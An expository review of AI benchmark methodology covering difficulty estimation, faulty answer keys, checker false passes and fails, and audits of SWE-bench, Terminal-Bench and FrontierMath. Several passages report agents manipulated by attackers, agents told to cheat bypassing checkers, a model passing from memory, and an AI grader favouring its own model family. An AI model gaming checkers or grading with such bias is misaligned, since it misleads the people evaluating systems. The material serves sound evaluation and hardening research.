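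Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, generalise the problem by treating a benchmark as a distribution of tasks along a difficulty scale. They estimate difficulties with IRT, rescale them from 0 (the easiest task) to 1 (the hardest), and compare the resulting distribution with a target. They measure the mismatch with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance tasks would have to move along the scale to match the target.

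By default, the target is an even spread of difficulty. For a benchmark of four tasks, the target points are the midpoints of four equal parts of the scale from 0 to 1, which are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Tasks with difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 are 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125 away from those points. The mismatch is the average of these distances, about 0.24. The other measure is the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring tasks, which is 0.8 here.

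### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark can distort the difference between two models by at most the mismatch multiplied by the steepest rate at which that difference changes along the scale.

Models A and B illustrate this if easy tasks are at 0 on the difficulty scale, hard tasks are at 1, and B's lead changes steadily in between. That lead goes from −5 points on easy tasks to 20 on hard ones, a change of 25. If half of a user's tasks are easy but 90% of the benchmark's are, 40% of the tasks would have to move the full length of the scale to make the two match, so the mismatch is 0.4. The benchmark can therefore distort B's lead by at most 0.4 × 25, or 10 points. Here the distortion is exactly 10, because B leads by 7.5 points on the user's tasks and trails by 2.5 on the benchmark. If B's lead on the user's tasks had been more than 10 points, a benchmark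 with this mismatch could not have reversed the order.

Another theorem justifies the even spread as a default. If nobody knows where on the scale two models differ, only an even spread is certain to preserve their average difference. However, whether a spread is even depends on the scale. Stretching the upper half of the scale would leave the tasks in the same order but make an evenly spread benchmark uneven.

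The last main theorem concerns a model that improves only on tasks within a certain stretch of the difficulty scale. If that stretch fits inside the largest gap in the benchmark's coverage, the benchmark may contain no task that shows the improvement, however many times its tasks are repeated. If the stretch is wider than the largest gap, at least one task must fall within it, and enough repetitions will reveal the improvement.

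The theorem describes a worst case, which doesn't fit well with how Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty. In the one-parameter model, higher ability raises the chance of passing every task, so an improvement can't be confined to a gap. Real improvements may be more local than the model allows, as Chen and colleagues' specialists suggest, but the theorem does not show how often progress falls inside a gap.

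### What 25 benchmarks look like

Sun and colleagues applied both measures to 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction-following and agent tasks. Ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10 from an even spread of difficulty, including MATH-500, MedQA and ScienceQA. ScienceQA had the largest mismatch, at 0.178. An uneven spread can be justified, for example if most of the benchmark's intended users have easy tasks. If the designers have stated no such purpose, a single average gives some difficulty levels more weight than others without a stated reason.

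Eight benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10, and six of these have 50 tasks or fewer. The largest gap, 0.217, was in AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, with 30 problems each, had gaps of 0.179 and 0.158, and in each the five largest gaps covered about half the scale. Small size doesn't fully explain the gaps, since the coding benchmark HumanEval has 164 tasks and a gap of 0.165. HumanEval was also the only benchmark to exceed both thresholds.

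The count of eight is less certain than the count of ten. Because the difficulty estimates are uncertain, the largest gap has a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041, compared with 0.006 to 0.020 for mismatch. The hard level of CORE-Bench, at 0.113, could easily be below the 0.10 threshold. Even so, the largest gap in a typical benchmark was almost four times as wide as in a benchmark of the same size with difficulties drawn at random from a uniform distribution.

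The rescaling also sets the top of each benchmark's scale at its own hardest task, so a benchmark with no difficult tasks can still have perfect coverage by these measures. Neither measure would reveal saturation, and a value of 0.5 can represent different difficulties on different benchmarks.

### Filling gaps with rewritten tasks

Sun and colleagues also propose a method, BenchFill, for adding tasks inside a gap. It targets the gap's midpoint and starts from the four existing tasks closest to that difficulty. A language model rewrites each into four new tasks, guided by nearby tasks and their difficulties. Another model checks the answers. The models that supplied the original results then attempt the new tasks, and IRT estimates each task's difficulty while holding the models' abilities fixed. The new tasks join the pool for the next round. After at most eight rounds, BenchFill selects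 the task closest to the midpoint for human experts to review.

On eight benchmarks, adding three tasks to each reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 32.7%, compared with 17.5% for a simpler rewriting method with the same budget. Three perfectly placed tasks would have achieved 35.1%. Sun and colleagues then made extended versions of four mathematics sets, for example expanding the 2024 AIME from 30 problems to 50.

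The chosen tasks missed their target difficulties by only 0.005 on average, but new runs would probably show larger misses. BenchFill can generate up to 128 candidates for a gap, and choosing the closest favours tasks whose estimates landed near the target by luck. BenchFill also only fills gaps between existing tasks, so it can't add tasks harder than the benchmark's hardest one.

### Few models, related models and old labels

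All these methods depend on difficulty estimates, which often come from only a few models. For the 21 benchmarks without agent tasks, Sun and colleagues used 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They ran each model on the AIME problems 32 times, which gives 384 results per problem. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated runs can reduce the noise in one model's results but don't add independent models to the sample. The precision of a difficulty estimate depends mainly on the number of distinct models.

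Sun and colleagues tested whether 12 models were enough by removing one at a time and estimating the difficulties again. Each new set of estimates correlated at 0.91 or higher with the originals, which shows that no single model determined the results. The result is weaker evidence that 12 different models would give the same difficulties, because each new set used 11 of the original 12.

The 12 models may also not be fully independent. Seven come from three developers, and models with similar training data may fail the same tasks for the same reasons. A task that exposes a weakness common to one family will then look hard in general. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, reduced this problem by choosing 114 models whose patterns of correct answers had pairwise correlations below 0.8.

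Standard IRT also assumes that one ability explains all the results. If it did, a stronger model would rarely do worse than a weaker one on the same task. This happened in only 4% of comparisons on the 2024 AIME, but in 26% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since Sun and colleagues ran each model on MedQA only four times, but others may come from differences in medical knowledge that a single ability score cannot represent.

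When Sun and colleagues tried statistical models with two or three abilities, most fits failed to settle on stable values. They conclude that the one-ability model is the most reliable choice for their data. The failed fits don't show that one ability is enough, since 12 AI models may be too few to distinguish two. Land and Bikel had more AI models and found a consistent pattern among reward models, which developers use to score other models' responses during training. Reward models did better than their overall ability predicted on benchmarks of preferred responses, and worse on factual questions. The deviations were modest, typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability across models.

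Difficulty labels also become less useful as models improve. Hofmann and colleagues note that tasks which none of the original models passed all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model better than all the originals will soon reach those tasks, and the old labels don't distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. They recommend refitting the labels regularly with results from newer models.

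Takayama and Shimizu partly address the shortage of models by getting more information from each one. On multiple-choice questions, some models provide a probability for each option. Two models may both choose the right answer, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.40, but both results are recorded as passes if only passes and fails are counted. Takayama and Shimizu fit the two-parameter model to probabilities where these exist and to passes and fails elsewhere, which puts AI models with and without probabilities on one scale.

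In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding models with probabilities improved the difficulty estimates more efficiently than adding models with only pass-or-fail results. Adding many pass-or-fail results to an already precise set of probabilities could even increase the error, because the method gave noisy and precise results equal weight. The simulations assumed that both kinds of result measure the same thing, but when Takayama and Shimizu combined real results from two leaderboards, they found that ability shifted systematically between the two testing procedures.

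The method is also of little use for agents, because an agent that works through a long task has no simple probability for the correct option. Neither does a model that reasons at length before answering.

### Selecting tasks that current models fail

Some designers use model results while building a benchmark, discarding every task that current models pass. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions released in 2025, contributors first tested their questions on several leading models, and only questions that the models could not answer went on to expert review. This filtering keeps a new benchmark from being saturated at release and saves reviewers' time.

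Filtering out the tasks that a particular model solves builds that model's weaknesses into the benchmark. Suppose models A and B each reliably solve half of a pool of tasks, and which tasks A solves is unrelated to which B solves. If the designer keeps only the tasks that A fails, A will score zero and B will score 50%, although they are equally able. Real models share many weaknesses, so the difference would usually be smaller, but comparing a model used in the filter with one that wasn't is still unfair to the first.

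Chance has a similar effect. If A passes a task on half of its attempts and the designer runs A on it only once, the task has an even chance of staying in the benchmark. If it stays, A will pass it half the time in later tests, so A's score will rise although the model has not changed. The initial score understates A's ability, and the later rise can look like progress.

Faulty tasks make the problem worse, because the filter usually keeps a task that produces false fails. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate tasks are faulty in this way and no model can pass them. If the models pass 80% of the 950 sound tasks, the filter keeps the other 190 and all 50 faulty ones, so 21% of the benchmark is faulty. If better models pass 95% of the sound tasks, the filter keeps only about 48 of them, and just over half of the benchmark is faulty. Human review after filtering is therefore more important when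 the filter uses better models.

Levels based on model failures also depend on what counts as a failure. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 600 cases in which an attacker tries to manipulate a tool-using agent. In one test, an LLM judge decided whether the model's written response went along with the attack. In a separate test on matched cases, the agent had working tools in an isolated environment, and a checker looked for harmful changes to files, emails, databases and other stored data.

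Failing the written test barely predicted harm in the other test. Across 12,000 matched pairs of runs, which covered four versions of the safety instructions, harm occurred in 3.1% of pairs where the written response had failed (56 of 1,834) and 2.9% of pairs where it had passed (291 of 10,166).

Tian and colleagues caution that the tests used separate runs, different prompts and different access to tools, so the 291 cases are not simply mistakes by the judge. But a designer who sorted the cases into difficulty levels by how often models failed the written test would probably learn little about which ones lead to harmful actions.

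### Using model results to find faulty tasks

The model results used to estimate difficulty can also reveal wrong answer keys. Stronger models give the listed answer to a sound question more often than weaker ones do, but they may give it less often when the key is wrong, because they are better at finding the true answer.

Land and Bikel turn this into a test with a four-parameter model:

P(pass) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

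The new parameter, d, is the pass rate that an arbitrarily strong model would approach. The method fits each question's curve twice, first with d fixed at 1, so that success tends to rise with ability, and then with d fixed at 0, so that it falls. On a falling curve with a discrimination of 1, a difficulty of 0 and c at 0.8, for example, a model of ability −1 matches the key 58% of the time, and a model of ability 1 only 22%. If the falling curve fits better, the method flags the question.

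They applied the test to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, some with factual answers and some that ask which of several responses is better. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had either wrong keys or no clearly best answer, compared with 3% of those not flagged. One question asked about business etiquette in Japan, and the response marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

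Land and Bikel read the flagged questions by hand and found three common sources of error. Some benchmarks label answers by a mechanical rule, such as whether a response meets a format requirement, even when another response serves the user better. Others copy mistakes from older benchmarks. In the remaining cases, no single answer is best, for example because two options are equivalent.

These precision figures may be too high. Land and Bikel's test looks for questions on which strong models disagree with the key, and they judged most of the keys by having GPT-5.4 combine the opinions of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, the test will flag a correct key and the judges will probably agree that the key is wrong. A simpler method, which counts how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5% precision on the top 200, so most of the signal comes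 from that disagreement.

Hofmann and colleagues provide evidence that depends less on strong models' judgments. They checked the questions that Fluid Benchmarking chose from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against an earlier project's error annotations. A random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptively chosen set contained 0.01. Questions with wrong answer keys tend to have low discrimination, so the method rarely selects them.

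Wrong answer keys can also reveal that a model has learned the benchmark rather than the skill. On the questions that Land and Bikel identified as mislabelled, one leading reward model agreed with the wrong key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to this kind of benchmark, but the results alone can't show which.

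These audits work less well on the tasks rated hardest. If every model fails a task, the results show no trend with ability, so the curve cannot distinguish a broken task from a very hard one. On a multiple-choice question, the models may all choose the same option that the key marks wrong, which suggests that the key is mistaken. Agents can fail a programming task in many different ways, so their failures rarely share an alternative answer that would reveal such a mistake.

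## Finding tasks that are hard for the wrong reason

A missing instruction, a crashed server or a checker that rejects correct work can give a task a pass rate of zero, just as real difficulty can. Auditors can't identify the cause from the pass rate alone, so they need other evidence, such as runs of the reference solution, logs of failed attempts and the judgement of subject experts.

### 125 tasks that no agent passed

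In September 2026, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues published an audit of Terminal-Bench 3, a recent version of the benchmark of command-line work. The audit covers 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. Of these, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by AI agents, and 4,668 were attempts by agents told to pass any way they could. The rest were 1,605 reference runs and 1,309 empty runs.

In the audit, 125 tasks had no honest pass, meaning a pass in an ordinary attempt. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ran a series of checks on each of these tasks in a fixed order and labeled the task according to the first row of the table that applied.

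| Check | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults account for at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| Strict evidence shows that an agent can pass by bypassing the checker | Passable only by bypass | 4 |
| At least one reference run exists, and every one passed | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
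| None of the above | Uncertified | 21 |

Two tasks with a 0% pass rate show why the labels are needed. Agents failed all 33 attempts at iron-codex, but the reference solution works and most of the failures were unrelated to infrastructure. The median failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens of output, so the agents did a lot of work before they failed. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in an infrastructure fault before any real work began, so only the iron-codex result is evidence about the agents' performance.

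The screen leaves 78 tasks, or 62%, as candidates for real difficulty. Of the other 47, the checks found a specific fault in 26. The remaining 21 are uncertified, with no recorded pass by the reference solution, so some of them may be sound.

The counts also depend on the rules. A task with a broken reference solution and an unreliable server appears only in the first row, so the table doesn't show how common each fault is. A bypass counts only if it leaves a lasting trace, such as a file, that defeats the check and that auditors can identify without relying on the score, so the count of four is probably too low.

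### How much certification establishes

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also report how the number of certified tasks shrinks as they add requirements. Of the 125 tasks, 85 have at least one recorded pass by the reference solution. Removing those with too many infrastructure faults leaves 79, and removing those with evidence of a bypass leaves 78. Only 25 of the 78 have two or more reference runs.

The other 53 therefore depend on a single run. If a task's environment works only four times in five, its reference solution still has an 80% chance of passing that run. A second run helps detect this, but testing whether the checker accepts other correct work would require an independent solution.

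Some labels also required judgement. A panel of automatic judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 contested runs, but its majority agreed with the hand labels on only 41. The exact infrastructure threshold mattered less, as moving it to nearby values changed the labels of one to three tasks. A deliberate attempt to overturn 12 selected labels changed none of them.

Even a correct label doesn't show that the agents failed at the part of the task the author meant to be hard. An agent might never reach a difficult statistical problem because it can't install the software. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues left such cases unresolved when the logs didn't show where the attempt went wrong. They propose, but have not run, an experiment that would add hints one at a time and keep everything else fixed. If an agent succeeded after a small hint, it had probably lacked information rather than ability.

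### Rejected tasks and the cost of a pass

Faulty tasks are common among submissions too. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined 555 submissions that the benchmark's maintainers closed without accepting. The most common reason was that a task was too easy, but the pass rates show that many of the other tasks were not too easy.

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
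| Poor quality or faulty metadata | 45% |
| Checker open to bypass | 41% |
| Broken or inconsistent results | 18% |
| Ambiguous or underspecified | 17% |
| Checker tied too closely to one solution, or task too hard | 10% |

Agents had attempted 349 of the rejected tasks, and for 42% of these, at most a fifth of attempts passed. A designer who looked only for low pass rates would have accepted many of them and had no reason to suspect the checkers that could be bypassed. The breakdown of reasons for rejection is approximate because a language model read each discussion once and chose a single main reason.

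Some designers look for these faults before release. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) accepted 56 of 182 research tasks submitted by physicists. Each contributor had to run leading agents on the task at least three times, and a reviewer from a related field checked the attempts for false passes and false fails. Common faults included ambiguous instructions and numerical tolerances so tight that a correct physical model would fail.

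For tasks that agents sometimes pass, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues tried a second measure of difficulty, the smallest number of output tokens in any honest pass. They compared 217 tasks with low pass rates and 129 with higher ones. The median task needed 24,829 tokens in the first group and 12,388 in the second. In 75% of random pairs with one task from each group, the task with the lower pass rate needed more tokens (an area under the ROC curve of 0.750).

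Part of this difference may come from measuring each task by the passing run that used the fewest tokens. A task with 15 recorded passes has more chances to produce a low count than a task with two. The lowest count would therefore tend to be higher on rarely passed tasks, even if a typical pass used the same number of tokens. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues add that token counts also reflect how wordy a model is, how its harness works and how often it retries. They present the result as a description of these runs rather than a measure of intrinsic difficulty.

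### Why checker errors matter most at the hardest levels

A screen of tasks that nobody passes can't find tasks that agents pass for the wrong reason. These false passes distort scores most where true success is rare. Let t be the share of attempts that truly succeed, f the false-pass rate (the share of unsuccessful attempts that the checker accepts) and m the false-fail rate (the share of successful attempts that it rejects). Then

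observed pass rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f.

The table shows the results for a checker with f = 5% and m = 2%.

| True success | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are false | Share of failures that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93.4% | 0.3% | 29% |
| 80% | 79.4% | 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 23.6% | 17% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 9.7% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 83% | 0.02% |

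The checker is equally accurate in every row. When the true success rate is 80%, few attempts are wrong, so the checker can accept only a few by mistake. At 5%, nearly every attempt is wrong, and it wrongly accepts almost as many attempts as truly succeed. On easy tasks, false fails make up a large share of the remaining failures.

With these error rates, the observed score is too high when the true success rate is below f/(f + m), or 71%, and too low when it is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds the same pattern, with a threshold of 75%, for an LLM judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A checker can therefore make a benchmark's hard levels look easier and its easy levels look harder, which narrows the measured differences between levels.

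False passes can also remove impossible tasks from an auditor's list. If each attempt at an unsolvable task has a 5% chance of being wrongly scored as a pass, and the errors are independent, the task has an 82% chance of at least one pass in 33 attempts. Real errors tend to cluster in particular tasks, so the true chance is usually lower. But a task with even one false pass would not be among the 125 that the Terminal-Bench audit examined.

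### Correcting a score, and why the false-pass rate is seldom known

If the error rates are known, rearranging the equation gives the true success rate:

t = (observed pass rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. For an observed rate of 9.65%, with f = 5% and m = 2%, the formula gives (0.0965 − 0.05)/0.93, or 5%.

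The correction is very sensitive to f at hard levels. The same observed rate would mean 7.0% true success if f were 3%, and 1.8% if f were 8%. For an observed rate of 79.4%, those two values of f give 80.4% and 79.3%. When f exceeds the observed pass rate, the formula gives a negative number, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces with zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a corrected score can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

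Estimating f requires a sample of attempts that experts have judged wrong. If a checker accepts 5 of 100 such attempts, the 95% interval for f runs from about 2% to 11%, which is too wide to be much use at a hard level. Larger samples need more expert time, and few people can recognise a subtle mistake in a very hard task.

Reviewing only the accepted attempts takes less work but doesn't give f. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of software security tasks, a simple automatic rule credited GPT-5.5 with 116 successes on Linux. A more thorough check confirmed 106 of them, so about 9% of the passes were false. But f is the ten false passes divided by the number of unsuccessful attempts, which may be much larger or smaller than 116. A stricter rule removed false passes but rejected some valid work.

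Some kinds of checker have an f close to zero, and their main problem is false fails. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which collects published error rates, reports that a rule-based checker on MATH-500 produced 10.4% false fails and no false passes. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation. When f is zero, the observed rate is t(1 − m), so a checker that rejects a tenth of correct answers lowers the score at every level by a tenth.

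A checker's settings can matter as much as its design. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of test cases. Papers almost never state the configuration, so two published scores may differ even if the models gave identical answers.

### The SWE-bench audits

An auditor who finds a failed attempt has to decide what was at fault. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) uses three categories: the model answered a sound question wrongly, the checker rejected a correct answer, or the question or its stored answer was defective. Auditors can be too quick to blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 checker defects found while building a set of tasks on reviving old software, including 24 that caused false fails and two that caused false passes. The researchers had first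 blamed the model in all but one case.

The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found mostly false fails. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 selected tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task never mentioned. One task, sympy-18199, comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs. The instruction describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed.

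The faulty 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of these could be passed without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%. However, GPT-5.2 had passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, so the model passed partly from memory.

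OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It audited that benchmark too, and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has retracted its recommendation.

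Systems can pass broken tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so broken tasks must make up at least 7.7 percentage points of an 80.3% score, or 14 points by the engineers' count. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that they accept incomplete work. Others have unstated requirements, which a model might meet by following the project's conventions, by luck or from memory. Adding all the broken tasks to a system's score would therefore count some of them twice.

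Underspecified instructions also cause false fails outside SWE-bench. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts on coding tasks and judged five to be wrong. All five were false fails on tasks whose descriptions left out details that the grader required.

### Errors in FrontierMath

Mathematics problems are hard to write correctly, even when each has a single stored answer to check against. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version in June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

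| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

Errors were about as common in Tier 4, the hardest tier, as in the others, but Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the rest. Epoch doesn't say why, but research-level problems may be harder to repair, since few people know the subject well enough.

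Wrong stored answers lower the best systems' scores most, because weak systems would have failed most of the problems anyway. The errors could therefore make a benchmark appear to have more room for progress than it has. The error totals don't show how much any system's score changed, since an error in a problem doesn't always change whether an answer is marked correct.

### Robot checkers that err in both directions

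*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) audits the checkers of 142 simulated robot tasks from three benchmarks and reports false passes and false fails separately. A language model read each task's instruction and wrote down what the robot had to achieve, then read the checker's code and wrote down what the checker would accept. Where the two differed, the model proposed a situation that the checker would judge wrongly and built it in the simulator.

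The model proposed 568 situations, and in 183 the original checker returned the predicted verdict. A second model looked at images of these scenes without seeing the code and rejected about two-thirds of them. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues were left with 61 defects in 49 tasks. Of these, 40 caused false passes and 21 caused false fails. Two human annotators confirmed all 61.

One task is to place an object on a stand. The checker tests whether the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the robot has sent the command to open its grippers. It ignores height and contact, so it recorded a success while the robot was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. Another task is to put a stapler on a mat. The checker rejected a stapler resting on the mat because it was turned by 5 degrees, although the instruction doesn't mention its angle.

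More defects caused false passes than false fails in RoboCasa365 (17 versus 1) and RoboTwin 2.0 (20 versus 11), while RoboDojo had more that caused false fails (9 versus 3). Checkers produced false passes when they left out part of the instruction and false fails when they added requirements to it.

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and used them to score real attempts by robot-control models. The repaired checkers also require success to last for one second, which guards against the momentary successes that Mensah and Kress-Gazit found in LIBERO. The verdicts changed on up to 9.1% of a model's attempts. On RoboDojo, the score of a model called VPP rose from 30.0% to 39.1%, which reduced the leader's advantage from 5.5 points to 0.9. The rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

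A checker's false-pass rate, f, can also differ between systems. On RoboTwin 2.0, the repaired checkers failed 10.0% of attempts by the model LingBot-VA. The original checkers had accepted 3.1 percentage points of these, so f was about 31%. For π0.5, the repaired checkers failed 57.7% of attempts, of which the originals had accepted 4.7 points, so f was about 8%. One reason for the difference is that models fail in different ways. On a bell-ringing task, π0.5 lost all its successes under the repaired checker because it stopped above the bell, while LingBot-VA kept all of its successes. Using one value of f for both models would have miscorrected at least one score.

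### The limits of self-audits

Many of these audits come from organisations with an interest in the results. OpenAI audited benchmarks on which it reports its own models' scores. Epoch corrected its own benchmark, which OpenAI funded and part of which only OpenAI can access. Ivan Bercovich, one of the Terminal-Bench auditors, co-wrote the benchmark's original paper. Insiders can see records that outsiders can't, but they also choose what to examine. They do sometimes publish unwelcome findings, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its advice to use SWE-bench Pro.

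The audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that an OpenAI model didn't reliably pass. That is an efficient way to find false fails, but it can't show how often the checker accepts bad work on the other 362 tasks. A developer also has more to gain from finding false fails, which make its models look worse, than from finding false passes. One way to find false passes is to ask software maintainers to review passing code.

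Automatic screening can also miss faulty tasks. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro saw only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged. If 5% of the other 445 were broken, the benchmark would have about 22 more faulty tasks. The engineers also named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%. In FrontierMath, Epoch eventually addressed more errors than the AI-assisted review had first flagged.

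AI reviewers may also favour related systems. When You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade physics research that another model had already graded, it was more lenient towards work by models of its own family. Song and colleagues weren't involved in building the checkers they audited, but their method depends on a language model to suggest possible defects. Human annotators checked a sample of 50 suggested defects that the image review had rejected and found that none were real. This supports the review stage, but neither this result nor the confirmed cases show how many defects the model failed to suggest.

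### Making checkers harder to bypass

An ordinary audit may miss flaws that appear only when a system looks for them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to search a benchmark for ways to score without doing the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and could get a nearly perfect score on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

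After one round of repairs, the original exploits mostly stopped working, but BenchJack soon found new ones on some benchmarks. These benchmarks tended to have weak separation between the agent's work and the scoring software, which a small repair can't correct. On four benchmarks with better separation, three rounds of repair reduced the share of vulnerable tasks to below 10%, and BenchJack could find no vulnerable tasks in two of them.

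In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). This figure measures how many tasks would be at risk if a system learned to cheat. It isn't a false-pass rate for ordinary attempts, because most users don't tell an agent to cheat.

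Zhong and colleagues then repaired the checkers with three AI agents. One looked for a way to pass without solving the task, another changed the checker to block it, and a third attempted the task properly to confirm that correct work still passed. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, a stronger attacking model's success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of ordinary attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, new tests that blocked a false claim of success also rejected legitimate solutions that used a different method.

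The third agent was essential. For KernelBench, the benchmark of code for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues at first tested the repairs with only the reference solution. The resulting checker accepted the reference solution and blocked every attack in the test set, but it rejected every legitimate attempt by two other models. The repairs had blocked a standard method of loading code that the task's instructions illustrate, and the test missed this because the reference solution didn't use that method. After Zhong and colleagues relaxed the excessive restrictions, the checker accepted 92% to 98% of ordinary attempts and still blocked the attacks.

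Whether a stricter checker is better depends on the difficulty level. Suppose that hardening the checker lowers the share of wrong solutions it accepts (f) from 5% to 2% but raises the share of correct solutions it rejects (m) from 2% to 16%. At 5% true success, the observed rate falls from 9.7% to 6.1%, much closer to the true rate. At 80% true success, it falls from 79.4% to 67.6%, much further from the true rate. A designer who hardens the checker in the same way for every task may make scores more accurate at the hardest level but less accurate at easier ones.

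If the checker has access only to the final state, and proper and improper work leave the same final state, changing the checker won't help. The designer then has to record more of what happens during the attempt or drop the task.

### A published record for each hard task

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend that benchmarks publish the evidence behind every task that no system passes. Their list covers the reference run, the empty run, the environment, the checker's integrity and whether the failed attempts reached the part of the task meant to be hard. The table combines this list with several additions suggested by the other audits.

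| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Solvability | Number and results of reference runs, and of any solution by somebody other than the task's author |
| Empty run | Whether the checker rejects an attempt that does nothing |
| Environment | Whether the required tools were reachable, and how many attempts ended in infrastructure faults |
| Attempts | Number of attempts, model versions, harness, budget and retry rules |
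| Checker | Version and settings, and the results of attempts to bypass it |
| False fails | Number of rejected attempts that experts read, and how many were correct |
| False passes | Number of wrong attempts in an expert-labelled sample, and how many the checker accepted |
| Cause of failure | How many failed attempts reached the part that the author meant to be hard |
| Auditors | Who reviewed the task, and their ties to the benchmark or the systems tested |
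| Open questions | Anything the reviewers could not settle |

The record should include the number of attempts because a score of zero is an estimate. Zero passes in 33 independent attempts, as on iron-codex, is consistent with a pass rate of up to about 9%. The record should include the sample sizes for the same reason. If no expert has read the rejected attempts, the entry for false fails should be "not checked" rather than zero.

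## Comparing automatic scores with expert review

Task audits look for faults in a checker. A more direct test of its scores is to give the same attempts to the people who would have to accept the work in practice and compare their verdicts with the checker's. In open-source software, those people are a project's maintainers, who decide whether to merge a patch into the main code.

The reviewers should not know whether a person or a model wrote each patch, because knowing could make them stricter or more lenient. They should also judge some human patches that the project has already merged. If they reject a third of these merged patches, they will probably reject some good AI patches too.

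### A pilot on 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* describes an August 2025 pilot in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. METR took the issues from its trial of developer productivity, where maintainers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of runs (95% interval: 19% to 57%). METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged none ready to merge.

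Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. The table shows the share of submissions with each kind of fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

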